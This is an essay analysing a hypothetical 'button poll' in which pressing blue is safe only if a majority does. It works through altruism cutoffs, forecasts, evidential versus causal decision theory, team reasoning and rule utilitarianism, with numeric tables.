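In the button poll, a tie puts N/2 lives at stake. Multiplying Ord's bound by N/2 shows that the expected number of strangers saved by pressing blue is at least the underdog's chance of winning. When red is the underdog, that chance is also a blue voter's risk of dying. Pressing blue is therefore at least as good, on average, as pressing red for anyone who thinks blue will probably win, holds a single-peaked belief and values strangers' lives as much as their own, even if they can't estimate how close the vote will be.

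The bound is much weaker when blue is likely to lose. If blue has a 25% chance of winning, voting blue gives her a 75% risk of death and saves at least 0.25 people on average. Blue is then certain to be worthwhile only if v is above 3. The true cutoff may be far lower, but finding it requires a fuller description of her belief.

### How much the answer depends on her beliefs

An equally concerned player can reasonably press either button. If she expects 45% of people to press blue, with the standard deviation of 10 points used above, she should press it too. If she expects 35%, her own death would outweigh the lives she could expect to save, so red is the better choice. Both forecasts are plausible, since nobody has ever faced this situation. Pressing red therefore doesn't show that someone places little value on other people's lives. Blue is also defensible for people who are much less than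 perfectly altruistic, provided they are fairly optimistic about how many others will press it.

Her confidence matters as well as her central guess. This table gives the cutoff for v at three different standard deviations.

| Expected blue share | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 45% | 0.35 | 0.39 | about 0.6 |
| 35% | 22.5 | 1.44 | about 1 |

More doubt about the result makes blue less attractive to someone who expects it to win comfortably, because her risk of dying rises, but more attractive to someone who expects a clear defeat, because a tie becomes more likely. With good information, the chance of a tie can be far below 1/N. In Gelman's example of a presidential election in California, 15 to 20 million people vote, but forecasts put the chance of a tie far below one in 20 million.

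When a player is very confident that blue will win, a small doubt can raise the cutoff sharply. Suppose she expects a 60% blue share with a standard deviation of only 2 points. Her risk of dying is then about 3 in 10 million, and the cutoff is about 0.008. If she also allows a 1% chance that only about 20% will press blue, her risk of dying rises to 1%, but a tie is no more likely than before, and the cutoff jumps to about 270. With the wider standard deviation of 10 points, the same 1% doubt moves the cutoff only from 0.13 to 0.14. A player who is nearly certain that blue will win has almost no chance of being needed, so a small risk of disaster is enough to outweigh that chance.

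A belief with two peaks causes the same problem. Suppose she thinks the blue share will be around either 30% or 70%, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 5 points around each. She has a 50% chance of dying if she presses blue, just as she would with a single peak at 50%. But the cutoff is about 370, compared with 0.25 for a single peak with a standard deviation of 10 points, because she thinks a near-tie is very unlikely. Widening each of the two peaks to a standard deviation of 10 points lowers the cutoff to 1.85.

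Ord considers it very implausible for beliefs about an upcoming election to have two peaks with almost no probability between them. Such beliefs are easier to defend in the button poll. Mulligan and Hunter mention the theory that elections tend to be close because candidates compete for the voter in the middle. Nothing comparable draws the button poll towards 50%. A player who expects most people to go along with the majority might well expect a large majority one way or the other, without knowing which.

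She therefore needs to consider how likely a near-tie is compared with a defeat, as well as whether blue will win. People who agree about blue's chance of winning can disagree widely about that comparison.

### If concern doesn't grow with the number of lives

Under the rule, saving four billion strangers is four billion times as good as saving one. If her concern grows more slowly than the number of people saved, N no longer cancels, and she has more reason to choose red in a large group.

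Suppose saving n strangers matters to her only √n times as much as saving one. If she expects a 60% blue share with a standard deviation of 10 points, the cutoff among 101 people is about 1. Among eight billion, she would have to value one stranger's life about 8,300 times as much as her own. The cutoff is also high, about 520, if she regards any number of deaths above a million as equally bad.

A good argument for proportional concern is that each person who would die has as much to lose whether a hundred others would die too or a billion. A player whose concern levels off treats some of those lives as worth less because so many other people are in danger. A player could accept proportional concern and still refuse to risk her life on a one-in-three-billion chance of being useful, but that would reflect her attitude to risk, not how much she values other people.

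A player's concern could also grow faster than the number of deaths. If half of humanity died at once, the survivors would lose many of the farmers, doctors and power station workers they depend on. Suppose she considers four billion simultaneous deaths twice as bad as the same number of separate ones. Every cutoff in the tables then halves. At an expected share of 35% and a standard deviation of 10 points, it falls from 1.44 to 0.72, and an equally concerned player should switch from red to blue.

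Love for particular people should hardly affect how someone votes in a large group. A mother might value her child's life more than her own and fear that the child will press blue. But her vote can save the child only if everyone else is tied, and among eight billion people that chance is far too small to justify a 16% risk of death for any one life. With these beliefs, only concern for a very large number of strangers can justify pressing blue. In a family of five, a tie is likely enough for her love for the child to determine her vote.

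Everyone she would save at a tie pressed blue, so the v in the rule is her concern for blue pressers, which may differ from her concern for strangers in general. If she thinks they took a needless risk and gives their lives half the usual weight, her concern for strangers in general must be twice what the rule would otherwise require before she should press blue.

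## If people want others to choose safely, why does anyone take the joint action?

A player's forecast of the vote also settles which button she should want other people to press. Suppose she values all strangers equally and is thinking about one of them, Anna. If Anna presses blue, she saves f(1/2)/2 people on average, where f(1/2) is the density of the player's belief at an even split. Anna also dies with probability F(1/2), the chance that blue falls short. When the player decided on her own vote, she weighed strangers' lives against her own, so her concern weight v mattered. Now every life at stake is a stranger's, and v cancels. She should want Anna to press blue only if

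f(1/2)/2 > F(1/2).

Two people who share a forecast and care about strangers at all therefore want Anna to make the same choice, even if one would die for two strangers and the other wouldn't die for a thousand. They want her to choose blue whenever the cutoff for v is below 1. Under the bell-shaped belief used earlier, with a standard deviation of 10 points, this happens when the expected blue share is above about 37%.

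| Expected blue share | Cutoff for v | Her own v | She presses | She wants Anna to press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.5 | Blue | Blue |
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.1 | Red | Blue |
| 35% | 1.44 | 1 | Red | Red |
| 35% | 1.44 | 2 | Blue | Red |

At an expected blue share of 35%, Anna would save 0.65 people on average by pressing blue, at a 93% risk of death. Even an impartial person would want her to press red, and would want the same for every other individual considered separately, but would still be very glad if 60% of the world pressed blue. Similarly, someone can beg each of her friends to stay away from an uprising that the regime will crush and still wish that the whole city would turn out.

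At an expected share of 60%, a player with a v of 0.1 wants strangers to press blue but presses red herself. This follows from her valuing her own life as much as ten strangers' lives, though it looks hypocritical. Other people's blue presses don't make her any safer, but they produce an outcome she cares about, and those people bear the risk. Concern for others therefore makes the poll resemble the villagers' bridge, which everyone wants but would rather someone else paid for.

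Robert Aumann's objection to talk in the stag hunt also applies once players care about each other. A selfish player who presses red has no reason to mislead anyone. But a mildly concerned player who expects 60% to press blue has a reason to recommend blue whichever button she presses, so her advice reveals little about her own vote.

The opposite combination, pressing blue while telling everyone else to press red, makes sense at 35% for someone who values a stranger's life at twice her own. Few people value strangers that highly, but anyone who thinks it acceptable to risk her own life but not other people's will behave in much the same way.

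### What a parent wants

A parent values her child more than strangers, so she may press blue herself but want her child to press red. Suppose she expects a 60% blue share, values her own life as much as five strangers' lives, and values her child's as much as a hundred. A blue press saves 1.21 strangers on average, whoever makes it, and carries a 16% risk of death. She weighs that risk to herself as 0.8 strangers' lives, which is less than 1.21, so she presses blue. She weighs the same risk to her child as 16 strangers' lives, so she wants the child to press red. She will want red for anyone she values more than about eight strangers.

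Her own death would also harm the child. If she counts that harm as equal to another five strangers' lives, the expected harm from risking her own life doubles to 1.6, and she should press red too. Two people with the same forecast and the same concern for strangers can therefore disagree because one has a family to look after.

Almost everyone is loved by someone. If each person followed the advice of whoever loved them most, too few people would press blue to reach the threshold, and anyone who pressed it by mistake would die.

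### The regress objection

Some people who favor red think pressing blue to save others is circular. Red pressers are safe, so pressing blue can save only other blue pressers, who pressed it for the same reason. If everyone had pressed red, nobody would have needed saving, and a blue majority only leaves everyone alive, as they were before the vote.

Some people take the joint action whatever they expect of others, because they misread the rules, can't tell the colors apart, or are too young to understand the question. The objection would be right if every player chose deliberately and everyone knew it. If a tenth of the players press at random, about half of them press blue, the joint action, which is 5% of all players. In a world of eight billion, that is 400 million people in danger before anyone tries to rescue them, and rescuing them gives others a reason to press blue too.

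Suppose one player in the five-person game presses blue by mistake. She survives only if at least two others also press blue, and if only one does, both die. Players who want to save her therefore have a reason to press blue, but they also have a coordination problem.

The objection is still partly right, because for the group as a whole, blue risks many lives to save far fewer. If 5% press blue regardless, a blue majority saves 400 million people compared with a world in which everyone else presses red. If blue only just fails, almost four billion people die, about nine in ten of whom chose blue deliberately.

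An individual voter faces a different decision, because she can't undo the others' votes. Rescuers who have pressed blue are in as much danger as the people they meant to help, and a pivotal vote saves all of them. The regress objection is therefore a good reason not to organise a blue movement that will probably fail, but a much weaker reason to ignore one that already exists.

The objection is strongest if nobody would press blue unconditionally but people suspect that somebody would. Some players then press blue to save people who don't exist, and others press it to save those players. Any deaths that follow were avoidable, because nobody would have been in danger without the suspicion. This could easily happen in a small group of competent adults, but not in a vote that covers everyone in the world, since some infants will certainly press blue.

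### The adviser's problem

Suppose an adviser can address everyone before the vote, and 5% will press blue whatever she recommends. If she recommends red and everyone else listens, 5% die. If she campaigns for blue and succeeds, nobody dies. If the campaign fails, it leaves 45% on blue, and all of them die. Writing s for the chance of success, the campaign costs fewer lives on average only if

(1 − s) × 45% < 5%.

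So s must exceed 8/9, or about 89%. Among eight billion people, she would be risking 3.2 billion additional deaths to save 400 million, so she needs odds better than 8 to 1.

In general, s must exceed 1 − u/b, where u is the share who die if she recommends red and b is the share who die if a blue campaign fails.

| Threshold | Blue share if she recommends red | Blue share if her blue campaign fails | Chance of success must exceed |
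|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 89% |
| 50% | 1% | 45% | 98% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 45% | 33% |
| 80% | 5% | 75% | 93% |
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 38% |

Raising the threshold to 80% weakens the case for blue in two ways. If a campaign falls five points short, 75% of people die instead of 45%, so the adviser needs odds of success of 14 to 1. Success is also much less likely, because a campaign that wins over 60% of the world, which would save everyone under majority rule, now fails and that 60% die.

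The higher threshold also changes what an impartial person should want individuals to do. At an expected share of 60%, it raises the cutoff for v above 1, so if she wanted Anna to press blue under majority rule, she now wants Anna to press red.

The figure of 8/9 also assumes that advice to press red works almost perfectly. If 30% would press blue despite it, the required chance of success falls to a third. In YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), 64% of American adults surveyed said they would press blue. If the whole world voted that way, nobody would die. A campaign for red that moved 20 percentage points of the vote would leave blue at 44%, and 3.5 billion people would die, even though everyone who followed the advice would be safe.

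Most advisers can't persuade everyone. An adviser who can persuade only a few people should use the same condition that applies to Anna, because each additional blue press changes the expected number of deaths by F(1/2) − f(1/2)/2. The next table uses the 10-point standard deviation and a population of eight billion.

| Expected blue share | Expected deaths | Lives saved on average by one more blue press, minus the presser's own risk |
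|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 billion | −0.98 |
| 35% | 2.5 billion | −0.29 |
| 45% | 2.2 billion | +1.07 |
| 60% | 0.6 billion | +1.05 |
| 70% | 0.08 billion | +0.25 |

Expected deaths peak when the expected share of blue votes is about 37%. Below that peak, a small campaign for blue increases expected deaths, and above it, a small campaign for red increases them. Raising the expected blue share from 35% to 36% adds about 18 million expected deaths, while raising it from 45% to 46% prevents about 90 million. But a campaign that could raise it from 35% to 60% would prevent about 1.9 billion. An adviser therefore needs to know how many people will follow her advice as well as how people are likely to vote.

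### If only the worst-off matter

So far the observer has added up lives. Konovalov and colleagues explain cooperation in their paid version of the game with a more flexible kind of concern, adapted from a model by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. A player's satisfaction is

(1 − λ) × her own payoff + λ × [δ × the lowest payoff in the group + (1 − δ) × the group's total].

Here λ measures how much she cares about others, and δ measures how much of that concern goes to whoever does worst. When δ is 0, λ is the same as v.

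With seven players and a 70% chance that each other player joins, a player who cares about the total payoff should join if λ is above 0.13. A player who cares only about the lowest payoff needs a λ above 0.28, because a pivotal player rescues three others, and this raises the lowest payoff no more than rescuing one would.

An onlooker who cares only about the lowest payoff can want a player to join even when an onlooker who adds up payoffs wants that player to stay safe. Suppose each player has only a 30% chance of joining. By joining, a given player would rescue 0.56 people on average, at a 74% risk of losing her own reward, so the onlooker who adds up payoffs wants her to stay safe. The onlooker who cares only about the lowest payoff wants her to join, because her joining lowers that payoff only if nobody else joins, which has a 12% chance, and raises it if exactly three others do, which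 has a 19% chance.

An onlooker who cares only about the worst-off person's payoff ignores further losses once at least one person is bound to lose, because they don't lower the minimum. She would send any number of people into a nearly hopeless attempt, since she counts only the small chance of success. That is a good reason to consider more than the worst-off person's payoff when advising others, even if concern for that payoff partly explains why people join.

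### Duties of rescue

The case for a duty to press blue usually starts from the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. As Kreuder presents it, a passer-by must save the child even if it ruins her shoes, so an action can be a duty even if it leaves her worse off. But someone who presses blue could die. Kreuder suggests that pressing blue may be supererogatory, meaning that it deserves praise but nobody deserves blame for not doing it.

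The strength of the duty should depend on the forecast. At an expected share of 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a blue presser takes a one-in-six chance of dying to save 1.2 people on average. Most people would admire a swimmer who attempted a rescue at those odds and wouldn't condemn one who refused. If the presser is confident enough to put the standard deviation at 2 points, her risk of dying falls to 3 in 10 million, roughly that of an ordinary car journey, and the expected number of other people she saves is about 130 times that risk. Refusing is then harder to defend. But hardly anyone could be entitled to that much confidence, as the earlier example of a 1% doubt showed.

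Kreuder also considers what each choice reveals about character. Pressing red might show callousness or cynicism about other people. Pressing blue might show recklessness, which Aristotle treats as an excess of the quality cowards lack. The choice alone doesn't establish any of these traits. At an expected share of 35%, pressing red isn't callous, since a perfectly impartial person would do the same and want others to do so. The expectation itself might be cynical, though it may also be correct.

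Kreuder also reports the argument that a failed blue vote would leave an uncooperative world, because the people most willing to make sacrifices would all have died. This is a reason to prevent a blue defeat, but it is also a reason for a considerate person not to join blue if it is going to lose anyway, since the survivors would lose her cooperation too.

### Risks people choose to take

A player who gives less weight to the lives of people who took a needless risk needs a higher v to justify pressing blue, and a large enough discount can change her choice to red. Suppose she gives full weight to the 5% who press blue by mistake and none to those who press it on purpose. If she expects 60% to press blue, her own blue press saves an average of 0.12 people who count, and the cutoff for v rises from 0.13 to 1.3. She should then press red even if she values a mistaken stranger's life as much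 as her own (v = 1).

Giving deliberate blue pressers no weight is hard to justify because most of them took the risk to help other people. People don't think a trapped firefighter's life matters less because she entered the burning house voluntarily. It is easier to accept giving somewhat less weight to those who pressed blue on a dare or to show off, but a voter can't rescue the other blue pressers without rescuing them too.

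Someone who persuades a million people to press blue makes a difference to each of them if blue loses, because they would have lived if she had kept quiet. Their consent reduces her responsibility, but less so if she exaggerated the chance of success or shamed them into it. She is even more responsible for the death of a small child whose hand she guided to the button. Someone who persuades enough people to press red that blue loses also makes a difference, but the people who die are those who didn't take her advice.

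### Do red pressers cause the deaths?

Guilt is a common reason for pressing blue. In Open Forum's *Them or us* (2026), Steven Conway, who teaches games at Swinburne University, lists it among the reasons blue pressers might give, along with worry about family and friends, fear of what people would think, and faith in humanity. Fear of exposure shouldn't count for much when the vote is private, but guilt still can, because it makes surviving a red victory less attractive. If guilt would take away half the value of the rest of a player's life, she loses only half as much by pressing blue in a losing vote, and every cutoff for v halves. Guilt alone makes blue the better choice only for someone who would rather die than live with having pressed red.

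Whether the guilt is deserved depends on how responsibility is divided among billions of people. The blog post *Red and blue pills* (2024) considers a vote in which R people press red and B people press blue and die. Each red presser might be culpable for all B deaths, for an equal share of B/R deaths, or for none. A blue presser might be culpable for her own death or for nothing. The post assumes that a good person cares most about being as little culpable as possible, and compares the buttons on that basis.

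The comparison favors blue if each red presser is culpable for every death, and red if none is. If red pressers share the blame equally, each is responsible for B/R deaths, the number of blue pressers divided by the number of red pressers. This is about a nineteenth of a death if 5% press blue and about four fifths if 45% do. Because the share is always less than one, the result depends on whether a blue presser is to blame for her own death.

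The post argues that everyone who presses red is fully culpable and therefore evil. In support, it claims that no legal system divides the blame for a murder among the conspirators. But conspirators agree on a plan and intend the victim to die, whereas red pressers have agreed on nothing and most hope that everyone survives. If blue fell short by more than one press, any red presser who had switched to blue would have saved nobody else and died too.

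Red pressers aren't all blameless, even if none of their individual votes was decisive. If people were responsible for what a group does only when their own act was decisive, nobody would be responsible for most of what large groups do. A red presser helped form the majority that left blue pressers to die. How bad that is should depend on what she could reasonably have done instead. Someone who mistook a small, worthwhile risk for a very high one and refused it bears some blame, though less than someone who saw that it was small and didn't care. Someone who correctly foresaw a heavy defeat bears very little. Whoever set up the vote bears far more blame than either.

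Minimising one's own culpability is also a poor guide to action. On the post's preferred view, a woman who knows that red is ahead by a billion votes should still press blue, even though she would die and save nobody, because she would then be culpable for at most one death instead of billions.

The post's appendix credits an X user called Ming with a further possibility, that blue pressers share the blame for one another's deaths because each pressed blue partly because they expected others to. The author replies that good people would press blue anyway, to keep their own culpability low. A better reply is that the vote is secret, so pressing blue can't draw anyone else in, though publicly promising to press it can.

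## Should you reason about your own vote or about everyone who thinks like you?

A secret vote can be evidence of how other people vote, even though it can't persuade them. Someone who reads the rules, worries about strangers and presses blue has learned that at least one person reacts that way. If billions of people share her instincts, many of them probably reacted the same way. The rule for pivotal votes depends on the assumption that her choice is no evidence of anyone else's. Without that assumption, a weak case for either blue or red can become overwhelming.

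### What a choice causes and what it indicates

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects, regardless of what the action merely indicates, as carrying an umbrella indicates rain but doesn't cause it. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that indicates the best expected outcome, whether or not the action causes that outcome.

Evidential and causal decision theory usually agree. The standard exception is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Evidential theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. Causal theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change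 what is in the closed box, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever it contains.

In the button poll, the other voters' choices are like the contents of the closed box in Newcomb's problem. A player's choice doesn't change theirs, but an evidential reasoner expects more of them to press blue if she does.

### One vote as a sample of the population

One response to the 2023 pill poll was a calculation that treats the player's own choice as a single observation of the population. It has five steps:

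1. Start from near-ignorance about x, the chance that a randomly chosen player presses blue. The calculation uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a U-shaped curve that is symmetrical around 50% and highest near 0% and 100%.
2. Update on her own choice. With a Beta distribution, observing a blue press adds 1 to the first number and observing a red press adds 1 to the second. Her belief becomes Beta(1.5, 0.5) if she presses blue and Beta(0.5, 1.5) if she presses red.
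3. Find the chance of a red majority. In a large group the blue share is practically equal to x, so this is the chance that x is below one half. It is 0.18 if she presses blue and 0.82 if she presses red.
4. Find how many others die on average. If she presses blue and blue loses, the average blue share is 31%, so the expected loss is 0.18 × 31%, or 5.7% of the others. If she presses red, it is 0.82 × 15%, or 12.5%.
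5. Compare the two. Pressing blue goes with 6.8 percentage points fewer deaths among the others and an 18% risk of her own.

With N other players and a concern weight of v, she should press blue if v × 0.068 × N is greater than 0.18, which means N must be above about 2.7/v. Since 1/v is the number of strangers she would die to save, there must be about 2.7 times that many other players. Someone who would die for a hundred strangers, but not for fewer, should press blue if there are more than about 270 others. The chance that her own vote is pivotal saves about a third of a person on average at any group size, which lowers the required number of other players by about five.

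Her press moves the expected blue share by the same amount however many people vote, so group size doesn't cancel as it did under the pivotal rule. Among eight billion people, 6.8 percentage points is about 550 million lives, while her risk stays at 18%. She should therefore press blue if she would give her life to save three billion people. A causal reasoner who starts from the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) belief but doesn't update on her own vote has a cutoff for v of 1.57 at any group size, so she should press red unless she values strangers' lives well above her own.

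### How much depends on the starting belief

In this calculation, one press moves the expected blue share from 25% to 75%. Such a large shift is hard to believe of a real population. It happens because a Beta(0.5, 0.5) belief has the weight of only one observation, so her own choice counts for as much as everything else she knows. The table shows the same calculation for other starting beliefs. The two numbers in each Beta distribution add up to its weight in observations.

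| Starting belief | Expected blue share | Her risk of dying if she presses blue | Change in others' deaths if she presses blue, not red | Others needed, per stranger she would die for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 18% | −6.8 points | 2.7 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 25% | −8.3 points | 3 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 50% | 46% | −3.5 points | 13 |
| Beta(12, 8) | 60% | 13% | −5.1 points | 2.6 |
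| Beta(9, 11) | 45% | 59% | −4.8 points | 12 |
| Beta(7, 13) | 35% | 87% | +0.6 points | Red is better |

The argument weakens surprisingly little when a player knows more. If her belief is as informative as a hundred observations, she needs thirteen other players for each stranger she would die for, and a world of eight billion people easily has enough.

Pessimism matters much more. The last three rows have about the same spread as the 10-point standard deviation used earlier. If an evidential reasoner expects a 35% blue share, her pressing blue is still evidence that the share is higher than she thought. But a somewhat higher share would probably still fall short of the threshold, and more people would die. In a world of eight billion, her pressing blue would then be associated with about 49 million more deaths among the others, so she should press red however much she cares about them.

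This test is almost the same as the one for an adviser with only a few followers. In a large group, the evidential reasoner's own life hardly affects the total, so she does what she would want any stranger to do. The mildly concerned player who pressed red while hoping that Anna would press blue would now press blue too.

The calculation also leaves out the poll results. If the votes in the pill poll were a random sample of how people would really choose, she would learn almost nothing from one more vote, and she could be so sure of a blue majority that both buttons would be safe. But people risked nothing by voting in that poll. With lives at stake, her own press is the only real choice she can observe, which is the best defence of starting from such a vague belief.

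### Who is like her?

Step 2 assumes that she is a random draw from the population. She might instead think she is unusual and count her choice as only a hundredth of an observation. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, she then needs about 600 other players, instead of 2.7, for each stranger she would die for before blue is the better choice. Among eight billion people, blue is still better for anyone who would die to save 13 million. With enough players, even a weak positive correlation between her choice and theirs is enough to favor blue.

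That should make her suspicious of the argument. If her choice counts as only a hundredth of an observation, she can hardly be sure that the correlation is positive at all. The reason for her choice also affects whom it is evidence about. If she pressed blue because she worked through a Beta distribution, her choice is mainly evidence about the few other people who would do the same. An impulsive choice is better evidence about people in general, but someone who chooses on impulse is less likely to have reasoned from that evidence.

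It may be more realistic to suppose that her choice is correlated with the choices of a specific group of like-minded people and is no evidence about what anyone else will choose. Suppose this group is 20% of the world, including her, and everyone in it presses the same button.

| Share of the world outside the block that presses blue | If the block presses red | If the block presses blue |
|---|---|---|
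| 55% | Everyone lives | Everyone lives |
| 40% | 40% die | Everyone lives |
| 20% | 20% die | 40% die |

The block decides the outcome if between 30% and 50% of the world presses blue without it. Pressing blue then saves about 40% of the world, while a failed attempt kills the block's members, who make up 20%. If they value everyone's life equally, they should press blue when a rescue is more than half as likely as a failure.

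So the block acts like a single voter with many votes. It is far more likely to be pivotal than one person, but it also risks far more lives by pressing blue. As the block shrinks, its condition for pressing blue becomes the impartial condition that applied to Anna.

### The causal reply

A causal decision theorist can accept the figures in the Beta calculation and reject the comparison in step 5. The 550 million lives are the difference between a population that leans blue and one that leans red, and her vote doesn't change which one she belongs to. Pressing blue could be the better choice only in a tie. Otherwise, if her population leans blue, the others will live whichever button she presses, and if it leans red, pressing blue kills her and saves nobody.

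In Newcomb's problem, evidential theorists can point out that people who take one box end up richer. That defence is weaker in the poll because, according to the calculation, blue pressers die 18% of the time and red pressers never do. Blue pressers tend to belong to populations in which more people survive, but a red presser in the same population benefits just as much.

Under causal theory, a player can still treat the way she leans before pressing as evidence, provided she judges both buttons by the same belief. If she leans towards blue, she updates to Beta(1.5, 0.5), and the pivotal rule gives a cutoff for v of 0.57. If she leans towards red, she updates to Beta(0.5, 1.5), and the cutoff is 2.57. A player who values strangers' lives as much as her own should therefore press whichever button she leans towards. Two people with the same values and information could follow opposite leanings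 without either making a mistake.

This also undermines the evidential case. Once she knows her own inclination, pressing gives her very little further evidence about other people, because she can already see in her thoughts whatever she has in common with them. Philosophers haven't settled the dispute between the two theories, but for a single secret vote the causal reply seems stronger, because the size of the evidential effect comes from comparing two populations and she can't choose between them.

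### The voter's illusion

People sometimes choose an action because it indicates a good outcome, even when it can't cause that outcome. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports two experiments on this. In the first, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others were told the opposite. On the second trial, their tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told went with a long life, although tolerating cold water for more or less time couldn't change how long they would live.

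In the second experiment, 315 undergraduates considered an imaginary election. The graduate-student notes in Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky* describe the set-up. Students were asked to imagine supporting Party A in a country with two parties, each with four million supporters, and four million independent voters. One group read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates and the independents would decide the result. The other group read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win.

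One student's vote had the same causal impact under both theories. But under the second, a student could take her own vote as a sign that like-minded supporters would vote too and that her party would win. Students were more likely under that theory to say they would vote and to think their decision would affect other supporters, which is why Quattrone and Tversky called the effect the voter's illusion.

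An evidential decision theorist wouldn't share that illusion, because she knows she influences nobody. The result shows that people respond to what their choices indicate, but not that they accept evidential theory. Tversky returned to the subject in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), which discusses "quasi-magical thinking" and treats some answers to Newcomb's problem as a failure to reason from consequences. The election experiment also has a simpler explanation, which is that a student who reads that her party's turnout will decide the result may feel she ought to do her share, even if she has no belief about influence or correlation. People also may not do in a real election what they say on a questionnaire. The cold-water experiment avoids that problem because the students actually had to keep their arms in the water.

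In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar their partner in a prisoner's dilemma was to them. Six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. One of the others, GPT 5.4 mini, defected at every level. Similarity increased cooperation much less in a game with more than two players.

### Superrationality

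The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a stronger link between players than correlation. A superrational player assumes that everyone else is superrational too, and that superrational players facing the same problem always reach the same answer. She therefore compares only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma she cooperates, because she does better if both players cooperate than if both defect.

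In the button poll, everyone lives if all players press red or if all press blue, so superrationality can't choose between the two. Letting players randomise doesn't help either. If everyone in a large group presses blue with a 90% chance, a blue majority is practically certain and everyone also lives. The theory rules out only strategies in which some people might press blue without reaching a majority, such as everyone tossing a coin.

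Small mistakes break the tie in favor of blue. If each player in a large group has a 1% chance of pressing the wrong button, about 1% die when everyone intends to press red, and practically nobody dies when everyone intends to press blue. But a player who expects others to misread the rules has reason to doubt that they are all superrational, and Hofstadter's assumption gives no basis for predicting what players who are not will do.

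### Asking what the group should do

In team reasoning, a player looks for the combination of actions that best serves the team's objective and then does her part in it. She doesn't need to predict that everyone will think alike. Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, contrast her question, "what should we do?", with the usual question in game theory, "what should I do?". Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the fullest versions of the theory.

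Gold and Sugden hold that whether an action is cooperative depends on the reasoning behind it. In one of their examples, two people want the same resource, and one always demands it while the other always backs down. Each person's choice is a best response to the other's, so the choices form a Nash equilibrium, but the two aren't doing anything together. A blue majority could also arise without cooperation, if each person pressed blue only because she was sure blue would win anyway.

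According to Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, team reasoning gives a definite answer when it is common knowledge that every member identifies with the group and wants to maximise its payoff, and when one combination of actions is better for the group than all the others. The stag hunt meets the last condition, because the hunters do best if both hunt stag. Team reasoning can therefore explain why players would choose the better-paying equilibrium. Gold and Colman (2018) note in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that standard game theory can't explain this choice.

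The button poll fails that condition. Everyone survives in all 17 equilibria of the five-person game, so the team has no reason to prefer any of them. Bacharach's theory also gives a reason selfish players might never think as a team here. He suggested that people are more likely to think in terms of "we" when a game has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another possible outcome, and the button poll has no such equilibrium for selfish players.

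Suppose each of the five players has a 1% chance of pressing the wrong button. If they all intend to press red, one person dies every twenty games on average. If they all intend to press blue, one dies every fifty thousand games. Everyone intending blue is now the single best plan, so team reasoning recommends it. Selten's test assumes the same mistakes but rejects universal blue because its players are selfish.

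Raising the threshold can reverse the advice. If all five people must press blue, a plan to press blue fails about 5% of the time, and four people usually die when it does. The expected loss is about 0.2 deaths, compared with 0.05 if everyone intends to press red, so a team should choose red.

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a member should do when she doesn't know who else is thinking as a team. For Sugden, she needs some assurance that the others will do their part. Nobody has that in a secret vote among eight billion strangers, so his theory doesn't require her to choose blue. In Bacharach's "circumspect" team reasoning, she looks for the best plan given the chance that some people aren't following it, which can favor either button.

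### Rules for voters

An act utilitarian asks which of her own actions would do the most good, while a rule utilitarian follows the rule that would do the most good if all rule utilitarians followed it. John Harsanyi, who developed risk dominance with Selten, used three voting examples in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977) to show that these two approaches can lead to very different behaviour.

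The blog post *Consequentialism and voting* (2014) examines an example from a later paper by Harsanyi. A thousand voters all favor a measure that passes only if every one of them votes, and voting is a minor nuisance. Harsanyi thought act utilitarians would stay home unless they were reasonably sure everyone else would vote, whereas rule utilitarians would vote and pass the measure.

The post disputes this with arithmetic. If voting lowers each person's welfare by one unit and the measure is worth 2,000 units in total, an act utilitarian should vote whenever the chance that all 999 others will vote is at least 1 in 2,000. If there is more than an even chance that someone will forget or fall ill, the rule of always voting does worse on average than staying at home, because it usually wastes everybody's effort.

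The same problem comes up in the button poll when the threshold is high. Here are the average deaths among a thousand people who all follow the same rule but press the wrong button 1% of the time.

| Blue presses needed | Everyone follows the rule "press red" | Everyone follows the rule "press blue" |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | 10 | Practically 0 |
| 980 | 10 | 1 or 2 |
| 990 | 10 | About 410 |
| 1,000 | 10 | About 990 |

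A rule utilitarian should press blue unless the threshold leaves almost no room for mistakes. If nobody ever made a mistake, nobody would die whether the rule was to press blue or to take the safe option, so she would have no reason to prefer either rule.

Act utilitarians can get stuck in a worse equilibrium that rule utilitarians would avoid. If each of the thousand expects the rest to follow the red rule, pressing blue would only add a death, so they all press red and ten die by mistake. In the comments under the post, its author accepts that, similarly, act utilitarians who have seen nobody vote in elections may reasonably keep staying at home. The author is tempted to require that ideal act utilitarians expect one another to aim for the best equilibrium, but admits that standard decision theory doesn't require this.

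Harsanyi's approach works best if everyone follows the rule. Feddersen and Sandroni (2006), in *A Theory of Participation in Elections*, adapt it to electorates in which people disagree and only some feel bound by any rule. No single vote is ever pivotal in their model, so it has to explain turnout in another way. *The Calculus of Ethical Voting* (2005), their companion paper, sets out the reasoning:

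1. Each citizen prefers one of two candidates and has her own cost of voting.
2. She considers possible rules for people who share her preference, such as "vote if it costs you less than an hour".
3. She ranks those rules by their results, taking the behaviour of the other side's supporters as given. A good result is a high chance of victory at a low total cost of voting.
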